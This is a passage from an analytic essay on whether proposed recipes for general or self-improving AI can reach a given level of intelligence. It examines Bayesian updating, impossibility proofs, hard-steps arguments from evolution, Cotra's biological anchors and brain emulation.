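A seed AI may need a quite different level of intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AGI from "recursive AI", which could do all of AI research and create much more advanced systems without people, and they note that such AI may arrive before or after AGI. A machine doesn't need a sense of rhythm to redesign a training program, but it probably needs some record of failed experiments. A claim about a core is therefore much easier to judge if it specifies the tasks the core will do.

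### Would people recognise the level?

People may agree on a definition and still disagree about whether a machine meets it. In a 2026 commentary in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued that by reasonable standards AI systems are already generally intelligent. They reasoned that people judge one another's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving, without examining anyone's brain, and should judge machines the same way.

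In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that a big enough look-up table, with a stored answer to every possible input, could produce the same behaviour as an intelligent system without having any intelligence. Nobody could build such a table, because 30 characters can form about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ different thousand-character messages, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin considers the size irrelevant, because he is arguing that behaviour doesn't define intelligence.

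He may be right about the meaning of the word. But someone who wants to know whether a core can design a better successor needs to know what the core can do. A program small enough to exist can't deal with a wide range of new problems by looking up the answers. Chalmers, the philosopher whose case for an intelligence explosion Thorstad criticised, similarly set consciousness aside in 2010 and measured intelligence by behaviour alone.

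Another reader, Daniel Story, noticed that Chen and his colleagues define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but dismiss the demand for bodily skills as a bias towards humans. People who disagree about whether a machine has reached general intelligence may just have different lists of tasks in mind. They can avoid this by writing the list before anyone builds the machine.

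### Must one understand intelligence to expect a recipe to work?

Yudkowsky's deeper complaint about his five recipes was that they came without an explanation of why they should produce intelligence. He recalled a man who admired neural networks because they solved problems and nobody knew how. Yudkowsky told him that not knowing how a thing works can't be what makes it work. He compared AI researchers to alchemists, who memorised what acids do to various substances and complained that the Philosopher's Stone was hard to make. In his view, the alchemists had no right to expect gold because they couldn't explain why any of their formulas should yield it. He wanted researchers to explain, step by step, how the operations in their designs would produce intelligence, without pointing to humans as an example. He thought neither the champions of logic nor the champions of neural networks could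 do this, which was why neither side ever asked the other to.

People can have good reason to trust a recipe they don't understand if it has worked before. Brewers made beer for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive, and they expected beer because the same steps had produced it the last time. The alchemists had no such record. A good record can take the place of understanding as long as the next case resembles the earlier ones. A brewer whose beer has always come out at 5% alcohol would be wrong to expect 40% from eight times as much sugar, because the alcohol kills the yeast long before that. Someone who aims at a level of intelligence that no machine has reached is also going beyond past results, and needs either a theory or a regular trend, such as the scaling laws for language models, to support the prediction.

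Hanson already doubted that enough deep insights existed, and he didn't expect understanding to come in the form Yudkowsky hoped for. He replied in their debate that some systems are just a mass of details, and that people can master them only by mastering the details. Yudkowsky answered that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from whether anyone will find them in a reasonable time.

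Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, has since produced some evidence relevant to both men's views. The first of the five recipes, which combines a great deal of computing power with the best available neural networks, is the closest to what worked. Nobody could have explained step by step how a language model would come to write programs or prove theorems, and nobody can fully explain it now. People can therefore build a very capable machine without understanding intelligence.

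The later success of neural networks doesn't show that the people who backed them in 2008 had good grounds for expecting it. Someone who bets his house on a horse and wins has still made a reckless bet. Yudkowsky had said that the belief in such a recipe might be true but that its supporters lacked the knowledge to justify it, and the later success is compatible with that. But he treated the lack of an explanation as a stronger reason for pessimism than it turned out to be.

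Hanson's record is mixed too. He called the idea of creating human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture "pure fantasy", yet that is close to how language models learn. But he also said that an AI would have to inherit large parts of what humanity already knows, and training on human writing is one way to do that. Yudkowsky thought that the first system couldn't leave out causal graphs or the basic rules of logic. Developers now leave both out of a language model's initial design, and the model learns whatever it understands of them during training.

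Yudkowsky also said that people who built an AI without understanding it would have no way to predict a good outcome. Deep learning's success does not weaken this point, because a record of growing ability is not evidence about what a machine will do with that ability.

Some people have treated understanding as a strict requirement. In 2012, David Deutsch claimed that nobody can build an AI without a fundamental new understanding of epistemology, the theory of knowledge. Armstrong and Sotala cite this claim in their classification of AI predictions. It is hard to say whether language models refute it, because we don't know what level of intelligence he would count as an AI.

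### Methods that people can extend

Chalmers proposed a way to get from one level to the next without a theory of intelligence. He called a method of building AI "extendible" if people can easily improve it to yield more intelligent systems. He argued that if people ever make a human-level AI, they will use an extendible method, that they will be able to extend it soon afterwards, and that the extended method will yield an AI more intelligent than any person. The last two steps follow from the definition, so the argument depends on the claim that the method will be extendible.

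Not every method of producing intelligence is extendible. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but Chalmers remarked that better sex doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain isn't clearly extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more exact copy is no more intelligent. However, programmers can improve almost any program, and researchers can refine a learning algorithm or let it learn for longer. Chalmers added that if the first human-level AI were a copied brain, it would probably help people find an extendible method. He thought it possible but not very plausible that humans happen to be at a limit, with no easy path to anything more intelligent.

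The weakness of the argument is that a method may be extendible only up to a point. A builder can extend a three-metre ladder to six metres and perhaps to twelve, but not to the Moon. Chalmers's definition hides this problem because it counts a method as extendible only if the improved version yields a more intelligent system, and whether it will do so at a new level is the question to be settled. The argument is most convincing for a short step beyond what a method has already achieved.

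It also gives no support to a team whose method has achieved nothing yet. Chalmers needed separate arguments that people would reach human-level AI in the first place. Language models have proved highly extendible over several generations, as he expected of learning algorithms, but developers extended them largely by adding data and computing power. Whether developers can extend them again therefore depends partly on whether they can afford more data and computing power.

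### How far should evidence move a sceptic?

Thorstad calls a claim extraordinary if it has a low probability before the evidence comes in. He holds that such a claim needs strong evidence, and that showing the claim is physically possible or that nothing rules it out isn't enough. He was writing about explosive growth in machine intelligence, but the same standard applies to a new recipe.

Bayes' theorem determines how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. Suppose a recipe starts with a 1% chance of reaching its stated level, so the odds are 1 to 99. Its inventors build a small version, which learns several unrelated skills. If this result is 20 times as likely when a recipe works as when it doesn't, the odds become 20 to 99, and the probability rises to 20/119, or about 17%.

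Counting cases helps explain why the answer is so low despite such strong evidence. Among 10,000 recipes of this kind, 100 work and 9,900 don't. If 80% of the good recipes and 4% of the bad ones produce a promising small version, then 80 good recipes and 396 bad ones look promising. Of those 476 recipes, 80 work, or about 17%.

A second result of the same strength would raise the probability to about 80% if it were independent of the first. Two tests of similar skills are not independent, because a fluke that helps with one is likely to help with the other.

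Someone who already accepts that intelligent machines are possible shouldn't think a particular recipe is more likely to work because its supporters point to the human brain. Brains exist whether or not the recipe works, so her estimate should stay at 1%.

The starting probability matters as much as the evidence. The same twentyfold evidence raises the probability that a recipe will work from 0.1% to only 2%, but from 10% to 69%. The record of earlier recipes whose designers were confident is a rough guide to the starting probability. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, quote Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, who said in 1957 that machines already thought, learned and created. He expected that in "a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. His forecast failed, as did the forecast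 by Lenat's team of when Cyc would learn mostly by itself.

Yudkowsky's early forecast is especially useful because he gave his reasons. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* includes his 1996 calculation, based on hardware trends, that a singularity would occur in 2021. By a singularity he meant, roughly, the point at which minds more intelligent than ours transform the world. In January 2001, he changed the expected date to 2008, with a range extending to 2020, and thought 2025 ridiculously late.

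His main reason was that he had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself" on a cluster of ordinary computers. He had also cut his estimate of the computing power needed by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000, after concluding that the brain needs so many parts working at once mainly because each part is so slow. Having a detailed design made him more confident but no more accurate. The dates passed without a singularity, and he later disowned what he had written up to 2001.

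Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession converts such a record into a probability. After n failures and no successes, it gives the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) chance of success, so 98 failed recipes would justify starting at 1%. But there is no agreed list of recipes to count, and the rule treats them all alike even though some have better prospects than others. Neural networks disappointed people for decades, in large part because data and computing power were scarce, and the same basic approach succeeded when researchers had more of both. A recipe that has already produced capable systems also deserves a higher starting probability than one that has produced nothing. It is reasonable to start far above 1% for a slightly larger language model, but not for an untested theory of mind.

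### Claims that no recipe can work

People who say that machines will never reach human level need the same kind of evidence, because their claim is also about a level, a set of recipes and an amount of resources. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts arguments against language models into five kinds: that no computer could produce human-level language, that the computation would take impossibly long, that a model can't learn the skill from a feasible amount of data, that its design can't represent the skill, and that human language isn't a computational process at all. Guerzhoy finds that a surprisingly large number of these arguments are really about learning, including some that seem to claim more. Such arguments are compatible with a machine having the ability, and count only against this recipe producing it with the resources people have.

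Van Rooij and colleagues go further than most sceptics by offering a proof. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. She may use any learning method, present or future, and she has perfect data. Each item pairs a situation s with something a person might do in it, and she can draw as many items as she likes from a distribution D. She must find a program A, no longer than some limit, such that

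Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of human-like behaviours in situation s, and n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation. The fraction is the chance that a random choice would be human-like. If two behaviours out of ten are human-like, a random choice succeeds 20% of the time, and Dr. Ingenia's program has to do only slightly better. The required improvement, ε(n), may shrink as situations grow more complex, but not too quickly. She doesn't have to find such a program every time, as long as her chance of finding one isn't negligible.

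Van Rooij and colleagues prove that this problem is intractable, meaning that no method can solve it in a time that grows only as a fixed power of n. When n is 100, n² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ, which grows faster than any fixed power of n, is about 10³⁰. Like most results of this kind, the proof relies on an assumption that experts widely believe but haven't proved, closely related to the assumption that P ≠ NP.

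The proof works by contradiction, using a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown to be intractable. The solver receives strings of binary digits, each labeled 0 or 1, and must determine whether some short, fast program gets every label right or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.

Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. The solver could give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", then test the resulting program on new strings. If the program beat guessing, a perfect program must exist. If repeated attempts all failed, a perfect program almost certainly doesn't exist. Her method would therefore solve an intractable puzzle quickly, which is impossible. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI people build in the next few decades will be at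 best a "decoy", which may look human but will differ from people in a vast number of situations.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this argument. Van Rooij and colleagues describe D as human behaviour, but their proof allows D to be any distribution that a computer can quickly sample from. A method that learns human behaviour might be useless on the strings in Hirahara's puzzle, and then there is no contradiction. The proof shows that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew. Similarly, no known method quickly solves every timetabling problem, but a particular school's timetable may still be easy to solve.

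Guerzhoy shows that one could replace human behaviour in the proof with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, without changing the mathematics. If the proof were sound, it would therefore also show that no machine can learn to classify those photographs, which neural networks have done for years. It would even show that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

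A repaired proof would need a precise mathematical description of human behaviour and an argument that such behaviour is hard to learn. It would also have to account for inductive bias. A network designed for images learns them far more easily than a blind search would, and some design may suit human behaviour equally well. One might argue that human behaviour is hard to learn because people can carry out any algorithm with pencil and paper, including ones whose results nobody can learn to predict. Guerzhoy answers that this may not be true, and that some of the unpredictable cases don't matter. Nobody can predict a message encrypted with a secret random key, for example, but an AI doesn't need to do that to be intelligent.

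The theorem also concerns the wrong level of intelligence for many purposes. Dr. Ingenia has to reproduce what people would do, but the makers of a seed AI want a machine that does certain tasks well. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess without learning from human games.

Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that machine learning can reach human level, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable. Van Rooij and colleagues are right that anyone who calls it inevitable should have a workable procedure for producing it. But their claim needs evidence about human behaviour in particular, which the theorem doesn't supply.

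In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy raises a problem for broader claims of intractability. If the Earth is a physical system, then a physical process has already produced creatures that speak. Anyone who says that no physical process could do this in a feasible time must suppose either that P equals NP or that an almost impossibly unlikely event happened on Earth. This doesn't affect the narrower claim about learning from samples of human behaviour, because evolution didn't learn from such samples.

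*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) makes the most sweeping claim, that no machine will ever achieve AGI. It argues that living things and the rest of nature behave in non-ergodic ways, which means, roughly, that past averages don't reliably predict the future. Mathematical models, it says, can't capture such behaviour, so computers can't either. The paper concedes that the test failures of current systems don't prove this. This is correct, because a young technology would fail many tests whether or not its goal was possible, so the failures hardly favour either view.

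The paper also says that the human brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation. If so, a mind can cope with such processes without an exact model of them. Autopilots already keep aircraft steady in turbulence that nobody can predict in detail. To rule out AGI, the paper would have to show that no machine can do what the brain does in such situations, and the unpredictability of nature doesn't show that.

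## What do the human brain and its evolution show?

The human brain shows that human-level intelligence, which some sceptics say no machine will ever achieve, is physically possible. The brain weighs about 1.5 kilograms, runs on about 20 watts and obeys the same laws of physics as everything else. It enables people to learn languages, prove theorems and design computers.

To conclude from the human brain that a computer could have general intelligence, we must also assume that a computer can carry out whatever makes the brain intelligent. A few scientists, such as the physicist Roger Penrose, think the brain relies on processes that no computer can imitate. Nobody has found such a process, and a computer with enough time can approximate the known chemistry of neurons very closely.

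People with opposite expectations can share this conclusion because it is modest. In 2013, Yudkowsky described a pessimistic case, the "intelligence fizzle", in which people can build an AI as capable as John von Neumann, since von Neumann himself was physically possible. But in this case the easy discoveries have already been made, so millions of these AIs achieve only a little more than one would and aren't worth their cost. The brain therefore doesn't show that a human-level machine could improve itself.

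The human brain shows roughly how little computation a mind needs. Yudkowsky (2021) argues in the dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that a builder with enough knowledge could make a human-level mind that uses fewer calculations than the brain does. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has time for only about a hundred sequential steps when it recognises a face. It compensates by using billions of neurons at once. A computer chip can take a billion sequential steps each second and can imitate parallel work by doing the parts in turn, but many tasks that need a long sequence of steps can't be split into parallel parts. The argument is plausible, but it concerns a builder who already knows the design, and a team with an untested recipe lacks that knowledge.

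### A mind from 750 megabytes

Yudkowsky has also pointed out how short the genetic instructions for the brain are. Human DNA has about three billion pairs of chemical letters. Each pair can take four values, so it holds two bits of information. The whole genome would therefore fit into about 750 megabytes, which is smaller than many film files.

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) uses estimates that the human brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ connections. At one byte each, a list of 10¹⁴ connections would be about 130,000 times as long as the genome. DNA therefore can't contain such a list and has to hold something more like rules for growing a brain and for letting experience adjust it. So a general learner can have a fairly short description, which counts against the idea that intelligence needs an enormous amount of hand-written detail.

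*Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, from the companion site to the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that much the same genes produced the people who chipped hand axes and the people who built nuclear reactors. If each skill needed its own inborn machinery, nobody could have built a reactor, because no ancestor had needed one. It concludes that the brain must exploit some regularity that many tasks share. This is good evidence that general intelligence is more than a list of separate tricks, although a shared regularity may still be very hard to find.

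The usual reply is that a genome does nothing by itself. It needs a living cell to read it, a mother's body to grow in, senses, and other people to learn from. Similarly, a computer program can be just one line long if it calls on a huge library of other code.

The cell is the less serious part of this objection. Cells build most of their machinery by following the same DNA, so counting the machinery separately would largely count the same information twice. But an egg needs working machinery from the start, and chemistry folds its proteins without any calculation. A programmer would have to simulate all this or find a substitute, so the 750 megabytes are not the length of a program that a computer could run.

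Culture matters more, because it affects the level a mind reaches. A child who grows up without language or teachers won't become a mathematician. But the first humans weren't given a culture. Brains much like ours created it, though this took many people and tens of thousands of years. A new mind built from equally short instructions might also need either a very long time with other minds or a great deal of teaching, which language models get from human writing.

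The size of the genome is also a poor guide to intelligence. A mouse's genome is about as long as a person's, so 750 megabytes can equally well produce a mind far less intelligent than ours. Even a short description is hard to find. The genome is six billion bits long, and Levin search is already hopeless for programs of a hundred bits.

Cotra doubted that researchers would build a network with only as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes. Each number would have to take part in millions of calculations at every step, compared with one to a hundred in an ordinary network. Researchers would have to learn how genes shape a brain or invent something equally good. She also calculated that, if so few numbers were enough, training a network to pick up new video games about as fast as a person would have cost only about $2.25 million. Researchers had tried to make networks that learn new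 games that quickly, but none had succeeded by 2020.

### Similar brains and different abilities

Human brains are built alike, yet people differ widely in ability. Some have inferred that small changes to a design must have large effects, so an AI as capable as the least intelligent person would soon match the most intelligent. If so, a method that produced a weak general intelligence would need only small changes to produce a strong one.

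Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, responds with an analogy about a yard full of rocket cars that look the same, though some go hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. A rocket car with a broken fuel tank takes only an afternoon to repair, because it already contains nearly all the design of a fast one. The first motor car was just as slow, but making it as fast as a rocket took a century or two of design.

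Harmful mutations may account for many of the differences between people, just as a broken tank can make one car slower than another of the same design. New mutations keep appearing as natural selection removes old ones, so people would differ in intelligence even if the design of the brain were very hard to improve. A weak AI is more like the first motor car, because there is no better version to copy. Grace's argument shows that the range of human ability is only weak evidence that the next steps will be easy, but it doesn't show that they will be hard.

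### What evolution's success does and doesn't show

Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. Engineers can plan, so it seems they should be able to do the same. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, compared this with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people built aircraft. Chalmers made a similar argument. Hall used evolution to answer the claim that every unintelligent process stalls, while Moravec and Chalmers used it to argue for the stronger claim that people could build a human-level AI before long.

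*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes two versions of the argument from evolution. In one, evolution's success shows that intelligence isn't a very hard problem, so engineers will probably solve it by some method. In the other, engineers will produce intelligence by running artificial evolution on fast computers. Both versions assume that intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution to produce, which the existence of people can't establish by itself.

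The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth doesn't show how likely it was to evolve, because only planets where it evolved have anyone on them to wonder about the odds. Similarly, a journalist who interviews only lottery winners can't infer the odds of winning from the fact that everyone she meets won. That would be true whether the chance was one in ten or one in a hundred million. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that evolution produces human-level intelligence on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. The inhabitants of that planet would look back on an unbroken line of successful ancestors, exactly as we do.

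Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom give an example in which God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each alone in a numbered room. Someone who discovers that she is in one of the first ten rooms must then judge how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

According to the *self-sampling assumption*, she should reason as if she were a random member of the people who exist. She would certainly be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but would have only a 1% chance of being there if it landed tails, so heads is a hundred times as likely as tails. The *self-indication assumption* adds that her existence is evidence that many people exist, which makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads before she sees her room number. Seeing the number cancels that advantage, so she should consider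 heads and tails equally likely.

Under the self-sampling assumption alone, our own evolution is no evidence that intelligence is easy to evolve, as long as we compare ourselves only with other intelligent beings. Adding the self-indication assumption makes it overwhelming evidence, because easy evolution would produce vastly more observers like us. The same reasoning would make us certain that the world contains infinitely many observers like us if we initially gave that idea any chance. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to drawing such strong conclusions about the world from almost no observation. A team that wants to persuade sceptics should not rely on these conclusions.

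### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Some evidence avoids the problem. Our existence guarantees that each ability we needed evolved at least once among our ancestors, but not that it evolved again in other animals. If it did, it was probably not very hard to evolve.

Complex learning has evolved several times from very simple beginnings. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal with an extremely simple nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. The line leading to crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago. A captive crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube, although nobody had trained her to. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools and can recognise themselves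 in mirrors.

Three kinds of luck could still be hidden. The worm-like ancestor already had neurons, which, as far as Shulman and Bostrom knew, had evolved only once. It may also have had some obscure feature that later made large brains possible. Similarly, animals evolved eyes many times, but always with proteins and genes that their common ancestor already had. Finally, the step from a crow's abilities to a person's has happened only once, and a crow's way of thinking may not scale up.

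The absence of a second human-level species is weaker evidence that such intelligence is hard to evolve than it seems, because humans have taken over the niche of the dominant tool-user and driven many species to extinction, so a second one might have had no chance to appear. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the separate evolution of intelligence in crows and elephants is evidence against extreme difficulty in getting from the first nervous systems to brains like theirs. That supports part of the argument from evolution, but it doesn't show how hard it is to get from those brains to human-level intelligence, which is what an AI developer most wants to know.

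### How many lucky steps were there?

The timing of evolution provides further evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligent life took about as long to appear as the Earth stays habitable, to within a factor of two. The two lengths of time have no obvious connection. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, Carter reasoned, we should find ourselves on a younger Earth. If it usually took far longer than a planet stays habitable, then on the few planets where it did evolve, it would tend to appear fairly late, as it did on ours. He concluded that intelligence is very unlikely to evolve in the time available, and that our ancestors must have passed through at least one improbable "hard step".

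Hanson illustrated the idea with a person who has one hour to open several locks by trial and error. Suppose one lock takes ten hours on average and another a million years, and we hear only about people who opened every lock in time. In those rare cases, both locks took about equally long, because both had to open within the hour. The time left at the end also tends to be about as long as the gap between one hard lock and the next.

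This lets us estimate how many hard steps there were. The chance of completing *n* of them within a time *t* grows in proportion to tⁿ. If people appeared 80% of the way through the Earth's habitable period, 0.8ⁿ is the share of successful planets that would complete all *n* steps at least as early. That share is 80% for one hard step, 21% for seven and about one in five billion for a hundred. Evolution therefore can't have needed hundreds of lucky breaks spread evenly through its history. Shulman and Bostrom add that, under this model, we can be highly confident that there was at most one hard step in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

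However, the calculation limits only the number of steps, because a single step with a one-in-a-million chance would produce the same timing as one with a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. If such an unlikely step was the first neuron, or the last change that made human thought possible, an engineer might need the same luck.

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in February 2025), Mills, Macalady and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. They consider the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals, and humans. Each seems to have happened only once, and the gaps between them average about 840 million years, roughly what Carter's model predicts.

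Mills and colleagues point out that an ability can evolve only once without being improbable. The first species to acquire it may prevent others from doing so by taking all the available space. It may also destroy the conditions that allowed the ability to evolve, as living things changed the conditions in which life began by adding oxygen to the air. Or the ability may have evolved several times, and all but one of the lines died out without leaving recognisable fossils. For example, biologists long thought that complex cells had captured photosynthetic bacteria only once, more than a billion years ago, until they found that an amoeba had done something very similar about 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if they had died out long ago, nobody would have any record of them.

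One explanation for the late arrival of people is the slow rise of oxygen. Humans need at least 53% to 59% of the present oxygen level, and the atmosphere didn't reliably reach that until about 400 million years ago. The Earth was therefore unfit for people for the first 91% of its history, however easily they might have evolved. Carter had said it was hard to think of any reason for such a delay.

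Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, and their own explanation works only if the changes in the atmosphere were likely. If the rise of oxygen was unlikely, intelligent life could still be very rare. But that would hardly matter to someone building an AI, because computers don't need oxygen. The reassessment removes one reason to think that intelligence is hard to find, but it gives no direct reason to think it is easy.

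### What would it cost to repeat evolution?

Even if evolution needed no special luck, it had an enormous number of animals and a very long time. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing power it would take to repeat the process, assuming that a billion years would be simulated in one year. They estimated that about 10²⁵ neurons are alive at any one time, most of them in insects and other small animals. Simulating them with a simple model that needs 1,000 operations a second for each neuron would take a computer that performs 10³⁷ operations a second. Their estimates ranged from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, depending on the level of detail. The fastest computer at the time could perform 10¹⁶.

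Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste. They don't have to reinvent the chemistry of living cells, defend their programs against parasites, or reward fast reflexes as well as good reasoning. They can also set tests that grow steadily harder. Shulman and Bostrom thought the efficiency gain might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude and saw no good way to choose between these figures. The experiments with artificial evolution have had far smaller budgets and more modest aims, so they don't show how large the gain would be.

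Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made a similar estimate as part of a forecast of when AI would transform the economy. She compared the computing needed to train such an AI with several quantities from biology, which she called biological anchors. For her evolution anchor, she estimated how many calculations animal brains have performed in total since the first neurons evolved.

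Most animals are very small, so she took the nematode, a tiny worm, as the typical ancestor. She assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, that each performed about 10⁴ operations a second, and that brains had existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds. Multiplying these gives

10²¹ × 10⁴ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ operations.

She made the estimate quickly, and each of the three figures could be wrong by a large factor. The estimate also leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and their surroundings. For example, simulating a worm in soil would require calculating how the soil moves.

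The lifetime anchor is much lower. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 10²⁴ in its first 32 years. Cotra thought training a machine would take roughly a thousand times as much computation, partly because babies start with abilities that evolution gave them. Between these extremes, she considered networks that are a little more powerful than the brain and learn about as efficiently as present networks. The computation needed to train them depends mainly on the delay between an action and feedback on whether it was a good one, which could be seconds or years.

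| What the computing is for | Operations |
|---|---|
| Training GPT-3, a leading language model of 2020 | about 10²³ |
| One human brain from birth to age 32 | about 10²⁴ |
| The largest training runs of 2026, at recent growth rates | a few times 10²⁶ |
| Training a network somewhat more powerful than the brain, by 2020 methods | about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ |
| All animal brains since the first neurons | about 10⁴¹ |

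The 2026 figure is extrapolated from an estimate, cited in Alexander (2026), *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, that the computing power used in training has grown 3.6-fold a year. Six years of that growth multiplies GPT-3's figure by about 2,200, but the evolution anchor is still hundreds of trillions of times larger. Better algorithms narrow the gap because each operation now achieves more. If they have made training three times as efficient every year, the largest runs are equivalent to about 10²⁹ operations with 2020 algorithms, and the anchor is still nearly a trillion times larger.

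By Cotra's figures, the largest training runs of 2026 use fewer operations than all the world's animal brains performed in an average minute of evolution. Yet the models they produce can write programs and prove theorems. Some advanced abilities therefore require far less computation than evolution used, at least for a machine that can learn from human writing. A machine without that writing might need much more than these training runs use.

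### Do biological figures tell us anything about AI?

Yudkowsky thinks such comparisons are nearly worthless. In the 2021 dialogue, he likens them to predicting that human-level AI will appear as soon as computers can draw 20 watts, because the brain runs on 20 watts. Nobody would accept that prediction, because everyone knows that brains and chips use energy in very different ways. He argues that they also use calculations in very different ways, and that comparing their calculations seems reasonable only because we know less about those differences.

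On his account, the computing power that an AI needs falls as its builders' knowledge grows. Predicting when it will fall low enough would require a graph of that knowledge and a rule for converting knowledge into computing power, and nobody has either. Moravec predicted human-level AI for about 2010 by matching computers to the brain. He was nearly right about the computers, but the AI didn't appear.

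The objection is convincing against using the brain to fix the exact amount of computing power an AI will need, but weaker against using it to set an upper limit. If engineers could rerun evolution, they would use computing power much as evolution did, so they would need no more than evolution used. Cotra used the evolution anchor mainly as an upper limit. She gave it only a 10% chance of being the best guide, but thought there was a 90% chance that this much computing power or less would be enough with the methods of 2020.

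If evolution on Earth was very lucky, one rerun would probably fail, and engineers might have to simulate a vast number of planets. The selection effect therefore undermines the upper bound on the computation needed, as well as the argument that intelligence is easy to produce. Even if the bound of 10⁴¹ operations is correct, it doesn't help a team that can run only 10²⁶, because it leaves open whether the team's recipe is enough.

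Cotra's forecast gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052 (Alexander 2022, *Biological Anchors*). Four years later, Alexander judged that the 2052 date had become implausible. Spending and chip prices had changed much as Cotra predicted, but algorithms had improved about 200% a year rather than the 30% she had expected. With the newer figures, a similar model gives a date of about 2030. Alexander also noted that Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's dates were too late. But he had understood Yudkowsky to expect a wholly new approach to replace deep learning, and none had.

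This record supports Cotra's way of measuring progress more than it supports the anchors. Her highest and lowest anchors roughly cancelled out, and Alexander couldn't tell whether the average came close because of her method or by luck. No one has yet built the kind of AI whose training compute she was estimating, so the true amount is unknown.

### Copying a brain

Another approach, brain emulation, would copy a biological brain. People would scan a brain in enough detail to record its neurons and connections, turn the scan into a computer model, and run it. They would give the model a real or simulated body so that it could sense and act.

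Copying a human brain gives an unusually direct reason to expect a known level of intelligence. A team that copies a mathematician's brain already knows that the design can do mathematics, while a team that trains a new kind of network has to argue that its design will produce intelligence. If the copy behaves as the original would, it has the mathematician's abilities, even if nobody understands how those abilities work.

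The only doubt is whether the copy would be accurate enough, because nobody knows how much detail matters. Using Shulman and Bostrom's figures per neuron, simulating a brain of 10¹¹ neurons takes about 10¹⁴ operations a second with a very simple model, 10¹⁷ with a realistic model of each neuron's electrical activity, and up to about 10²¹ with a model that divides each neuron into many interacting parts. The largest supercomputers of 2025 could perform somewhat more than 10¹⁸, so they could run a human brain at full speed if one of the simpler models is good enough, but not if the most detailed one is necessary.

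A scan also shows a brain at only one moment. It may show where two neurons meet, but not how strongly one affects the other or how experience will change that effect. Yudkowsky's dialogue gives the long-lasting strengthening of connections as an example of something that could need more computing than people expect. If a model left out this strengthening, the copied mathematician might remember her old theorems but be unable to learn new ones, which would make her a poor core for a seed AI.

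The best-known cautionary example is the nematode *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Biologists published a nearly complete map of the connections between them in 1986. Almost forty years later, nobody had turned the map into a model that could do everything the worm does, largely because the map doesn't show how each neuron behaves.

Researchers have gone further with the fruit fly. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of an adult fly's whole brain, showing about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a working model in which all the neurons followed the same simple rule and differed mainly in their connections. When they switched on the neurons that taste sugar, the activity spread to the neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed. Experiments with live flies confirmed most of the predictions tested. In 2026 the company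 Eon Systems connected a model of this kind to a simulated fly's body. The map stopped at the neck, so other software had to turn the brain's signals into leg movements.

These results are encouraging because the map alone predicted so much. But feeding and grooming are largely inborn reflexes, and a model with fixed connections can't learn. Doing the same for a mammal is much further off. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain, with about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. A human brain is more than a million times larger than that sample.

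Researchers can test brain emulation on small animals first, which is an advantage over most other routes to general intelligence. They can compare an emulated fly with a real one to find where the copy goes wrong. If copies of a fly, then a fish, then a mouse could each learn what the living animal learns, there would be good reason to expect the same of a human copy, although its makers would still have to scan a far larger brain. Nobody has yet emulated even a worm that well.

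## Can tests and measured trends show what level a recipe will reach?

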